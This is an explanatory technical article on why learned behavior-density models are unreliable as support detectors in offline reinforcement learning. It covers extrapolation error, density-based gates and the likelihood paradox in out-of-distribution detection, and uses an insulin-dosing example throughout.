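# When learned behavior-density models fail as support detectors in offline reinforcement learning

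## How offline reinforcement learning uses behavior density as a gate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make a sequence of decisions that collects as much numerical reward as possible. In the usual, online form, the program learns by trial and error, acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to derive a rule for future decisions solely from a fixed log of decisions that other people or machines made in the past. This is attractive where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in medicine, driving and robotics. However, the log contains the consequences of only the actions that those people or machines took.

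Many offline methods estimate how likely the past decision-maker was to take each action. They treat likely actions as supported by the log and penalize or exclude the rest.

### States, actions and the log

Insulin dosing is a convenient running example. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022) trained dosing rules for 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes in a simulator of human metabolism. A sensor measures each patient's glucose every three minutes, and a pump delivers a continuous background dose of insulin.

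The state $s$ is the information available when a decision is made. Here it consists of nine glucose readings spread over the last four hours, plus estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate are still active in the body. The action $a$ is the background dose, which can take any value in a range. The reward $r$ is the negative of a clinical risk score that penalizes low glucose more than high glucose. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The log consists of rows $(s, a, r, s')$, where $s'$ is the next state.

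Each patient's log held 100,000 rows, or about 208 days of data. The doses came from a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that uses the current deviation of glucose from a target, the accumulated deviation, and its rate of change. Emerson and colleagues added random noise to these doses to vary the data. The best offline method they tried raised the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range from 61.6% to 65.3%, so a learned policy can do better than the controller that supplied its data.

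To improve on the log, a method needs to compare actions by their long-run consequences. The Q-function does this. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further in the future. The best achievable Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

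$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

Training turns this equation into a regression problem. For each row of the log, the algorithm computes the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward it. Using the algorithm's own estimate for the next state in the target is called bootstrapping. When actions are continuous, the algorithm cannot check every $a'$, so a second network, the policy, learns to output the action with the highest estimated value.

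### Extrapolation error

Suppose that in state $s$ the controller gave a dose of 1.0 units per hour and the patient moved to state $s'$. Near $s'$, the logged doses all lie between 0.8 and 1.2, but the pump can deliver up to 5. The regression target for the logged pair $(s, 1.0)$ depends on the maximum estimated value at $s'$ over all doses the pump can deliver. No logged data constrain the network's output for a dose of 5 at $s'$, so that output is an extrapolation.

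Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The estimated value of any particular dose can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum over many doses favors those whose values are too high, so scattered errors become a persistent overestimate.

Bootstrapping then carries the overestimate backward. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the total error after $k$ rounds of training as $\zeta_k$ and the fitting error that round $k$ adds as $\delta_k$, which gives

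$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Training never directly reduces $\delta_k$ for pairs outside the log, so it is likely to be large there. Discounting shrinks the resulting overestimates only slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 50 at one state still adds about 18 to the estimate a hundred steps (five hours of the patient's time) earlier, provided that the inflated values remain the maximum at each step in between.

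An online learner would recover from this by trying the dose of 5, observing a bad outcome and lowering its estimate. A learner limited to a fixed log cannot run that test. For small problems, where a table stores one value for each state and action, Fujimoto and colleagues show that Q-learning on the log converges to the optimal values for a fictitious environment. In that environment, every unlogged pair ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table. The learned value of an untried dose is therefore just its initial value. A neural network instead guesses the value from other data. That guess may be better or worse than an arbitrary initial value, and the log contains no data to determine which.

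Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and three kinds of log. One came from a million steps of very noisy exploration, one from an expert, and one from an agent that was still learning. In the last case, the offline learner used the same algorithm as the acting agent and trained on the same data at the same time, but it did worse than that agent in every trial. With the expert's log, the learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern on a simulated running robot. Actual returns were negative while estimated values were enormous, and a larger log did not fix the problem.

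Giving more weight to the rows that the new policy would visit most does not help either. Reweighting can correct the proportions of state-action pairs in a log, but, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out, it cannot reconstruct pairs that are absent. The remaining option is to exclude those pairs from the maximum over actions.

### Behavior density, support and the restricted maximum

The behavior policy $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that chose the actions in the log. The behavior density $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is the probability density it assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. For a continuous dose, this density is probability per unit of dose, so it can exceed 1 and its value depends on the units.

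The behavior policy $\pi_\beta$ usually has no known formula. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses records of clinicians adjusting devices that support a patient's circulation. Such a log contains expert actions but no explicit policy, so a method that needs the policy's probabilities must first estimate them. In the insulin log, the PID formula is known, but it uses the accumulated deviation of glucose over the whole run, while the state covers only four hours. The same state can therefore go with different doses even before any noise is added. In one test, Emerson and colleagues also filled gaps in the sensor data with the target glucose value, so the state did not distinguish a filled gap from a real reading of that value. The behavior density at such a state mixes the two situations.

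The support of the behavior policy is the set of actions it could take in a given state. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the exact definition, $\{a : \pi_\beta(a|s) > 0\}$. When the noise in the log is Gaussian, this set includes actions too improbable to appear in any log of realistic size. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to the logged treatments on a normalized scale, then projects the result back into the admissible range. Every admissible treatment is then in the support, even one twenty standard deviations from the unperturbed treatment.

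A threshold deals with this. The ε-support is the set $\{a : \pi_\beta(a|s) > \varepsilon\}$ for some chosen $\varepsilon > 0$. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, building on the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, use it to define the supported backup. A backup is one application of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and this one takes its maximum only over supported actions:

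$$\mathcal{T}_\varepsilon Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' :\, \pi_\beta(a'|s') > \varepsilon} Q(s',a')\,\Big]$$

In the dosing example, the maximum at $s'$ now covers only doses from roughly 0.8 to 1.2, so the dose of 5 cannot enter the target, however high its estimated value. For finite problems, Fujimoto and colleagues had already restricted the maximum to state-action pairs that appear in the log. They proved that, in a deterministic environment, a policy can be evaluated without error from the log for all reward functions if and only if it never leaves the logged pairs. Checking whether a pair is in the log is of little use with continuous doses, because the same dose almost never recurs in the same state, so density is the natural replacement.

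The restriction may exclude the best action. Let $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ be the largest change that the restriction makes to a single backup of $Q^*$. Wu and colleagues show that the values from the supported backup differ from the true optimum by at most $\alpha(\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. Raising $\varepsilon$ shrinks the permitted set and can increase this difference, while lowering $\varepsilon$ readmits actions with little data.

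Kumar and colleagues bound the second side of the trade-off with a coefficient that measures how far permitted policies can stray from the logged states. The bound has a term proportional to $1/f(\varepsilon)$, where $f(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest probability, under the log's distribution, of any state reachable through permitted actions, and is assumed to be positive. If a policy can reach a barely logged state by a chain of individually well-supported actions, $f(\varepsilon)$ is close to zero and the bound is nearly useless. So even when the true behavior density is known, restricting actions gives protection only where the log also covers the states.

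A support constraint is looser than requiring the new policy to resemble the behavior policy. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), a survey, also draws this distinction. If the behavior policy chose doses almost at random, a policy that had to stay close to it would be almost random as well. Mao and colleagues bound the possible improvement using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the divergence between the two policies is at most $\kappa$ in every state, the new policy's expected return can exceed the behavior policy's by at most $V_{\max}\sqrt{\kappa}/(\sqrt{2}(1-\gamma))$, where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. A support constraint doesn't impose this cap, and it lets the new policy choose a good dose every time even if the behavior policy rarely chose it.

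### Four forms of gate

All of this assumes access to $\pi_\beta$. In practice, a method has only a density estimator $\hat\pi_\beta$ fitted to the log. A gate is any rule that uses the estimator's score to allow, penalize or refuse an action, or to hand the decision to a person. The gate makes a false acceptance when it allows an action that the log does not support, and a false rejection when it refuses one that the log does support.

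The most direct gate is a hard threshold that accepts an action if $\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s) > \log\varepsilon$ and rejects it otherwise. This rule is hard to train by gradient descent because the gradient of a step function is zero on both sides of the step. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a fixed bonus $\lambda$ for any action inside the estimated ε-support, then replaces the step with a steep S-shaped curve. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a safe region by a density threshold, set from the average likelihood of the training batch, but enforces it through a penalty term. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and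 colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a classifier to label each combination of patient state and treatment as inside or outside the data, but only keeps the expected discounted count of outside labels below a limit, so the policy may still produce some combinations outside the data.

A penalty in the policy loss drops the cutoff altogether. Wu and colleagues, whose algorithm goes by the name SPOT, train the policy to minimize

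$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) - \lambda \log \hat\pi_\beta(\pi(s)\,|\,s)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivation begins with the requirement that the density exceed $\varepsilon$ in every state. That is an enormous number of constraints, so the method substitutes a requirement on the average over logged states, and then converts the average into a penalty. Something is lost at each step. An average can look healthy while the density is very low in a few states, and a penalty sets a price where the original constraint set a limit. If one dose has a tenth of the estimated density of another, the policy will prefer it once its estimated value is higher by more than $\lambda \ln 10$, or about $2.3\lambda$. A large enough overestimate in $Q$ can pay for any finite drop in density.

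Gao and colleagues criticize the penalty for the opposite fault, that it keeps pushing the policy toward common actions even when the alternatives are well inside the support. In a small grid problem, it kept the policy choosing a bad move because that move was frequent in the data. They concede that their own threshold-like term needs a more accurate estimator, since a small error near the boundary switches the whole bonus on or off but would barely change a smooth penalty.

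Another approach samples a handful of candidate doses for the current state from a generator trained to imitate the log, then takes the candidate with the highest Q-value, as in the BCQ algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues. This approach never computes a score for an arbitrary action, but density still affects which actions are considered, because the generator seldom produces an action to which it assigns low probability. The number of candidates acts roughly like $\varepsilon$, because drawing more of them makes a rare action more likely to be included.

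The last form applies while the policy is in use. The policy recommends a dose, the estimator scores it, and if the score is too low, a clinician decides instead. Other work on deferral in medicine also hands decisions to clinicians, but mostly uses different triggers. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), on antibiotic prescription, adds "defer" to the list of actions and gives it the reward of the doctor's own choice plus a bonus that controls how readily the policy defers. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) uses a model of long-term outcomes and their uncertainty to decide when to defer.

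Using the density estimator to trigger deferral also changes the states at which it must be accurate. The supported backup and the policy penalty apply it to new actions at logged states, while a deferral trigger applies it at the patient's current state, which may be unlike any in the log.

### How the estimators produce a score

The simplest estimator is a cloned Gaussian. A network takes the state and outputs a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, and training adjusts both to make the logged actions as probable as possible. For a single dose the score is

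$$\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s) = -\frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma(s)^2} - \log\sigma(s) - \tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

where the last $\pi$ is the number and not a policy. The score is high if the dose lies close to the predicted mean, on a scale that the network itself sets through $\sigma(s)$.

A conditional variational autoencoder can represent more complicated distributions. It supposes that a hidden variable $z$, drawn from a standard Gaussian, helps to determine the action. A decoder network gives $p(a|z,s)$, and the model's density for an action is the integral of this over all values of $z$. That integral is intractable, so a second network, the encoder $q(z|a,s)$, guesses which hidden values could have produced the action. The usual score is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

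$$\text{ELBO}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|a,s)}\big[\log p(a|z,s)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z|a,s)\,\|\,p(z|s)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the action from the encoder's guess. The second subtracts a charge for guesses that depart from the Gaussian prior $p(z|s)$. As the name implies, the ELBO is a lower bound on the model's log-density, and the gap has an exact form:

$$\log p(a|s) - \text{ELBO}(s,a) = \text{KL}\big(q(z|a,s)\,\|\,p(z|a,s)\big)$$

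The gap is the divergence between the encoder's approximation and the true posterior, which is the distribution of hidden values that the decoder and prior imply for that action. It varies with the state and the action, so two doses with equal density under the model can receive different scores. Averaging over several samples of $z$ inside the logarithm tightens the bound, but Wu and colleagues saw no performance gain from this and kept the plain ELBO. The bound applies to the model's density $p(a|s)$ and does not guarantee anything about the behavior density $\pi_\beta(a|s)$, which the model may overestimate or underestimate.

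A normalizing flow avoids the gap. It learns an invertible map $f$ that turns actions into simple noise, and the change-of-variables rule gives the density directly:

$$\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s) = \log p_{\text{noise}}\big(f(a;s)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(a;s)}{\partial a}\right|$$

The determinant accounts for how much the map stretches or compresses the space around the action. Zhang and colleagues chose a flow for this reason, and trained it partly by likelihood and partly against a second network trained to distinguish generated samples from logged ones. The score is exact for the fitted model, but the fitted model may still match the behavior policy poorly.

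Diffusion models score actions less directly. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to logged actions, and a network learns to predict the noise from the corrupted action and the state. To score a new dose, Gao and colleagues corrupt it in the same way and measure the squared error of the network's prediction. They take a small error as a sign that the dose resembles the logged ones, and use the error to approximate the negative log-density. The approximation leaves out constants and weighting terms, so any threshold must be set on the error's own scale.

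Any of these estimators can return a confident score at a state that isn't in the log, even though the log contains no evidence about what the behavior policy would have done there. A policy optimized against the estimator can also find actions that the estimator wrongly scores as familiar.

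## Why a high density score does not establish support

A gate that used the exact behavior density $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ would identify the support, but when the behavior policy has Gaussian noise, the support includes every action. Offline learning requires enough evidence in the log about an action to estimate its value reliably, and density is a poor measure of that evidence even when it is exact.

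### Density, counts and uncertainty

An invented version of the dosing example shows the problem. Take a group of similar states in which 99% of the logged doses follow one protocol and scatter around 1.0 units per hour, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 1% follow a second protocol and scatter around 3.0, with the same standard deviation. A density threshold of 0.27 looks reasonable here. It is the density two standard deviations from the center of the common protocol, so it accepts about 95% of the doses that protocol produces. But the density of the second protocol peaks at

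$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{0.2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.02$$

so the gate rejects all of its doses. If the log holds a million decisions at these states, about 10,000 of them are examples of what the gate has just refused.

| Dose and behavior policy | Exact density | Logged doses within 0.1, per million | Verdict at 0.27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, two protocols | 1.97 | 379,000 | accept |
| 2.0, two protocols | 0.000007 | 3 | reject |
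| 3.0, two protocols | 0.02 | 3,800 | reject |
| 2.0, uniform from 0 to 5 | 0.2 | 40,000 | reject |

In the last row, the behavior policy picks doses uniformly between 0 and 5. Its density is 0.2 throughout that range, so the same threshold rejects every dose, even though the log has plenty of data across the whole range.

Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would fix both cases, but only because the log is so large. With a thousand decisions instead of a million, the second protocol would have about ten examples, but its density would still be 0.02, so it would still pass. The original threshold can also accept a dose with little support. In a log of 20 decisions, a dose of 1.39 still has a density of 0.3 and passes, although only about one logged dose is within 0.1 of it.

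The expected number of logged examples near a state and action makes the gap explicit:

$$\mathbb{E}[n(s,a)] \approx N \, d(s)\, \pi_\beta(a|s)\, \Delta_s \Delta_a$$

Here $N$ is the size of the log, $d(s)$ is the density of logged states, and $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_a$ are the sizes of the neighborhoods that count as near. The behavior density $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is one of five factors. If $d(s)$ is close to zero, the log may contain no nearby examples even when $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is large, so unlogged states need separate treatment.

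Counts are more relevant than density, but they are not the same as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data rather than randomness in the behavior. If individual outcomes vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $n$ independent examples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The average immediate outcome for the 3,800 examples near a dose of 3.0 therefore has a standard error of about $\sigma/62$. A few examples might be enough if outcomes hardly vary and change smoothly with the dose. But if the sicker patients got the second protocol and the log does not record how sick they were, the estimate can be wrong even with thousands of examples.

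Uncertainty about the behavior density is also different from uncertainty about an action's effects. An engineer who knew the PID controller's formula and all of its inputs would know the behavior density exactly, but could not infer from that knowledge what happens at doses the controller never gave.

### The same action in different coordinates

Another defect is that a density value, unlike a count of a fixed set of examples, depends on how the software represents the action.

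Many continuous-control policies compute an unbounded number $u$ and then set $a = \tanh(u)$, which keeps the action between −1 and 1. The two numbers describe the same action, but their densities differ:

$$p_U(u) = p_A(a)\left|\frac{da}{du}\right| = p_A(a)\,(1-a^2)$$

At $a = 0.99$, the factor $1-a^2$ is about 0.02, so an action with a density of 5 in terms of $a$ has a density of 0.10 in terms of $u$. A threshold of 0.27 accepts the action using the density in $a$ but rejects it using the density in $u$, even though the logged data are the same.

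The tanh factor varies from action to action, so it changes the ranking of actions as well as their densities. Rescaling the threshold would correct for a change of units, which multiplies every density by the same constant, but it cannot correct for a change in ranking. An action at $a = 0$ with density 0.5 has that density in both coordinates, yet it ranks below the action at $a = 0.99$ when density is measured in $a$ and above it when density is measured in $u$. The choice of coordinate also affects methods that use a penalty of $-\lambda \log \hat\pi_\beta$. Scoring in $u$ adds about $3.9\lambda$ to the penalty at $a = 0.99$, which pushes the policy away from the limits of its range regardless of the data there.

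Le Lan and Dinh (2020) generalize this observation in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates should not affect whether a point is judged an anomaly, since it preserves all the information. Thresholding a density violates this principle, and the violation can be arbitrarily large. For any strictly positive density on a convex space, and any continuous target score bounded away from zero, they construct coordinates in which each point's density equals its target score.

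The simplest case is a single dose, which we can replace with its percentile among the doses that the behavior policy gives. Because percentiles are uniformly distributed, every dose then has a density of exactly 1, and a density gate can't distinguish doses in the nearly empty gap between the two protocols from any others.

Le Lan and Dinh show that requiring a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, in the new coordinates does not solve this problem in two or more dimensions. They build a transformation that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of any two chosen points, including an inlier and an outlier.

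Engineers choose coordinates for reasons unrelated to support. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of cameras, whose manufacturers tune sensors and processing for other purposes. For actions, an engineer might choose between torque and joint angle, or between a dose and its logarithm. The theorem means that a density threshold depends on an assumption about coordinates that more data will not remove, though it doesn't imply that ordinary choices are disastrous.

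A ratio of two densities avoids the dependence on coordinates. If the gate scores $\pi_\beta(a|s)/b(a|s)$, where $b$ is some background distribution over actions, a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the ratio requires choosing $b$, which amounts to guessing what unsupported actions look like. An ordinary density threshold is equivalent to choosing a uniform $b$ in whatever coordinates the software uses. Counting nearby examples requires a similar choice, because "within 0.1" covers different doses on a linear and a logarithmic scale.

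### Higher likelihood for foreign images

The discussion so far concerns exact densities. The best-known evidence about learned densities comes from image recognition, where researchers had proposed the same kind of gate. They would fit a density model to the training images and refuse to classify any image with a low score.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a normalizing flow for images. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored held-out CIFAR-10 images and images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each image in either set consists of 3,072 numbers. They reported the scores in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by 3,072, so a lower value means a higher likelihood.

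A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher density to SVHN images of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to held-out CIFAR-10 images. The SVHN images averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 images 3.464, where fewer bits mean higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the average SVHN image had roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of the average CIFAR-10 image. Similarly, a Glow model trained on pictures of clothes averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on held-out clothes and 1.833 on handwritten digits.

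A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, showed the same effect as Glow. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. It occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower scores, as expected. Images of a single flat color scored highest of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

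Nalisnick and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five Glow models. Averaging might have removed the high scores if they were accidents of one training run, but the results were nearly identical.

### Competing explanations and the tests they produced

The original explanation was variance. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the gap in average log-likelihood between a foreign distribution $q$ and the training distribution $p^*$, assuming that both have the same mean $x_0$:

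$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

For a simplified form of Glow, the curvature term in an expansion of the log-likelihood is negative, so when two datasets have similar means, the one with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three color channels. The theory also predicts that reducing an image's contrast should raise its score, and it does. The expansion is crude, so it explains only approximately why SVHN scores higher than CIFAR-10, and it does not provide a way to detect whether an input lies within the support of the training data.

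*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from a fact about high-dimensional Gaussians. The density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ away, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For $d = 3{,}072$, that distance is about 55 standard deviations. These samples lie in what information theorists call the typical set, the points whose log-density is close to its average value.

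Their test therefore flags scores that are too high as well as scores that are too low. It averages the negative log-likelihood over a batch of $M$ inputs and compares the result with the training average, using resampled validation data to set the tolerance. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches at $M = 2$ and all of them at $M = 10$, with false alarms on about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It failed when data from another dataset got scores typical of the training data. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images had nearly the same distribution as those of faces, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them.

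A gate has to judge one action at a time, so the batch is a real limitation. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, ran a single-image version alongside a method of their own. They suspected that the likelihood was mostly measuring how simple an image is. They checked this by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks, and its likelihood rose at each step. Across a dozen image collections, the correlation between a model's likelihood and an image's compressed file size was −0.9 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10. Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood:

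$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

$S$ is high when a general-purpose compressor encodes an image in fewer bits than the trained model does. $S$ is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background distribution.

The table gives their results for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random foreign image as more foreign than a random training image. Chance is 0.5, and values far below it mean the method usually ranks the training image as more foreign.

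| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | Single-image typicality | Complexity-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

The typicality test fixes the inverted case but worsens the result on faces. The complexity correction improves all three results, though how much depends on the compressor. Using the older PNG format instead of a modern one lowers the SVHN figure to 0.787.

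Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an account that covers most of the others. For data from any distribution $Q$, the average log-likelihood under a model $P_\theta$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathbb{H}[Q]$$

The divergence measures how foreign the data are, which is what a detector should respond to. The entropy $\mathbb{H}[Q]$ measures how spread out they are and does not depend on the model. Foreign data with much lower entropy than the training data can get a higher average score, even from a perfect model. Low variance and short compressed files are both signs of low entropy, so these explanations seem to me to be versions of the same one.

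The decomposition also explains why likelihood ratios work. The log-ratio to a background model is the difference between two expressions that both contain $\mathbb{H}[Q]$, so the entropy cancels on average. Typicality tests adjust only for the entropy of the training data, so foreign data with a larger divergence and a smaller entropy can have the same average score as the training data and pass. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure experimentally how much each term contributes.

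Le Lan and Dinh also concede that poor model fit must be part of the explanation if photographs and house numbers never overlap. In that case, the divergence from a perfect model is infinite, and a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, which real models do not. But they doubt that the two never overlap, because the slightest Gaussian noise in either collection makes them do so. Similarly, when a gate uses a density score, a high score is always an estimator error if the behavior policy could never take the action, but even an exact density can mislead if the action is merely very rare.

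### Likelihood-based detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still pursue likelihood scoring. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes it as a central paradigm for detection with generative models. The paper criticizes the remedies for its failures, including ratios, complexity corrections and typicality, because they all reduce the model to one or a few numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) treats the raw likelihood as unreliable. It maps each input back to the noise from which a flow would generate it, then tests whether that noise looks Gaussian. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) continues work on the entropy explanation.

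Another remedy accounts for epistemic uncertainty by penalizing inputs whose estimated densities vary across an ensemble of models. The paper that introduced it reported an AUROC of 1.000 on the SVHN problem, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate the method's performance.

Better density models need not be better detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment that starts with a Gaussian model that fits the training data well and gradually replaces its covariance with the identity matrix. The fit gets worse, but detection improves at every step. The paper also finds that a diffusion transformer, a much newer generator than Glow, can fail badly at detection. Stronger generative models therefore cannot be relied on to fix the gate.

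Results on tabular data are much more favorable. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple flow on the normal rows of 47 datasets, most with fewer than 100 features, and used its likelihood to detect anomalies. The flow had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods compared, at 0.858. It tended to assign anomalies higher likelihood than normal rows on only one dataset, where its AUROC was 0.465 and most of the other methods also scored below 0.5.

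### From images to action vectors

The action with the highest density can be far from every logged action if actions have enough dimensions. Actions in offline reinforcement learning usually have between one and a few dozen, far fewer than images. As an idealized example, suppose that a controller adds independent Gaussian noise to each component of its action, and that the log holds a million such actions for the same state. The mean action has the highest density regardless of the number of dimensions. In one dimension, many logged actions lie close to the mean. In six dimensions, the nearest is about 0.2 standard deviations away. That distance grows to about 2 standard deviations in 24 dimensions and about 52 in 3,072 dimensions.

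So the highest-density action has close neighbors in a log of that size for a one-dimensional dose or a six-jointed robot, but not for an action with 24 independent components. In the 24-component case, its density is still $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times that of a typical logged action.

A typicality test would be the wrong response to this. It checks whether an input looks like a random draw from the behavior policy, but an offline learner is supposed to pick good actions consistently, so its choices should not look like random draws. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a two-sided test on single actions accepts the mean action in six dimensions but rejects it in 24. Yet the mean is what the controller would have done without noise, and if outcomes vary smoothly, the surrounding examples probably provide a good deal of information about it. Nalisnick and colleagues also designed their test for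 data with more than 500 dimensions.

Low dimension alone does not guarantee a correct ranking. Kim and colleagues compressed images to a small number of independent components and repeated the CIFAR-10 and SVHN comparison. The AUROC rose from 0.23 with 1,024 components to 0.31 with 30, still below 0.5, so the ranking remained inverted. They attribute the good results on tabular data partly to weak correlations between features. Robot actions may lack this advantage because joints move together. A policy that outputs 16 future steps for a seven-jointed arm produces 112 numbers at once, and consecutive steps are nearly identical. Such action sequences probably fall between tables and images, but these experiments did not include them.

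The tabular result also concerns anomalies that were already collected and labeled. It shows that wholesale inversion is rare for data of this size, but not that a gate remains reliable when policy optimization searches for the estimator's errors.

One failure occurs even in low dimensions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained a flow on two-dimensional points from two well-separated clusters. A flow transforms its starting noise continuously, so it can't split a single Gaussian into two separate pieces, and some density remains between the clusters. Points in the gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, against −3.25 for real data, so the flow made them only about five times less likely. When the starting noise also had two clusters, their average log-likelihood fell to −40.11. This fix required choosing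 the number of clusters and assigning the training points to them in advance.

A cloned Gaussian does worse on the two insulin protocols. Fitted to that log, it has a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Its density is about 0.003 at a dose of 2.0, which is in the gap, and about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ at a dose of 3.0, the center of the second protocol. The exact densities are 0.000007 and 0.02, respectively. Any threshold low enough to accept the second protocol also accepts the gap, where a million decisions contain about three examples.

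The image results apply most directly to gates that model states and actions jointly. If the state includes a camera image, the joint density has thousands of dimensions even when the action has six, and a plain, low-contrast scene could raise the score regardless of the action. A gate that uses only $\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$ avoids this problem because it doesn't score the state, but its score therefore contains no term for how familiar the state is.

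## What the estimator says about states absent from the log

A gate that scores actions with $\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$ compares each action with the others available in the same state. A state is unlogged if no logged state is close enough to provide evidence about behavior there. The log supports no action at an unlogged state, so every action the gate accepts there is a false acceptance. How many it accepts depends on what the fitted model outputs where the training data did not constrain it.

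### No term in the loss

Density estimators usually learn by maximum likelihood. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\hat\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)$$

where the sum runs over the rows of the log. Every term involves a logged state. Suppose that $s^*$ is an unlogged state, and that we replace the model's distribution there with a narrow peak at the maximum dose, a narrow peak at zero, or a uniform distribution. The loss is the same in all three cases, so the log cannot favor one of them over the others. In practice, the network's output at $s^*$ is a by-product of the weights that fit the logged states, and it depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the length of training.

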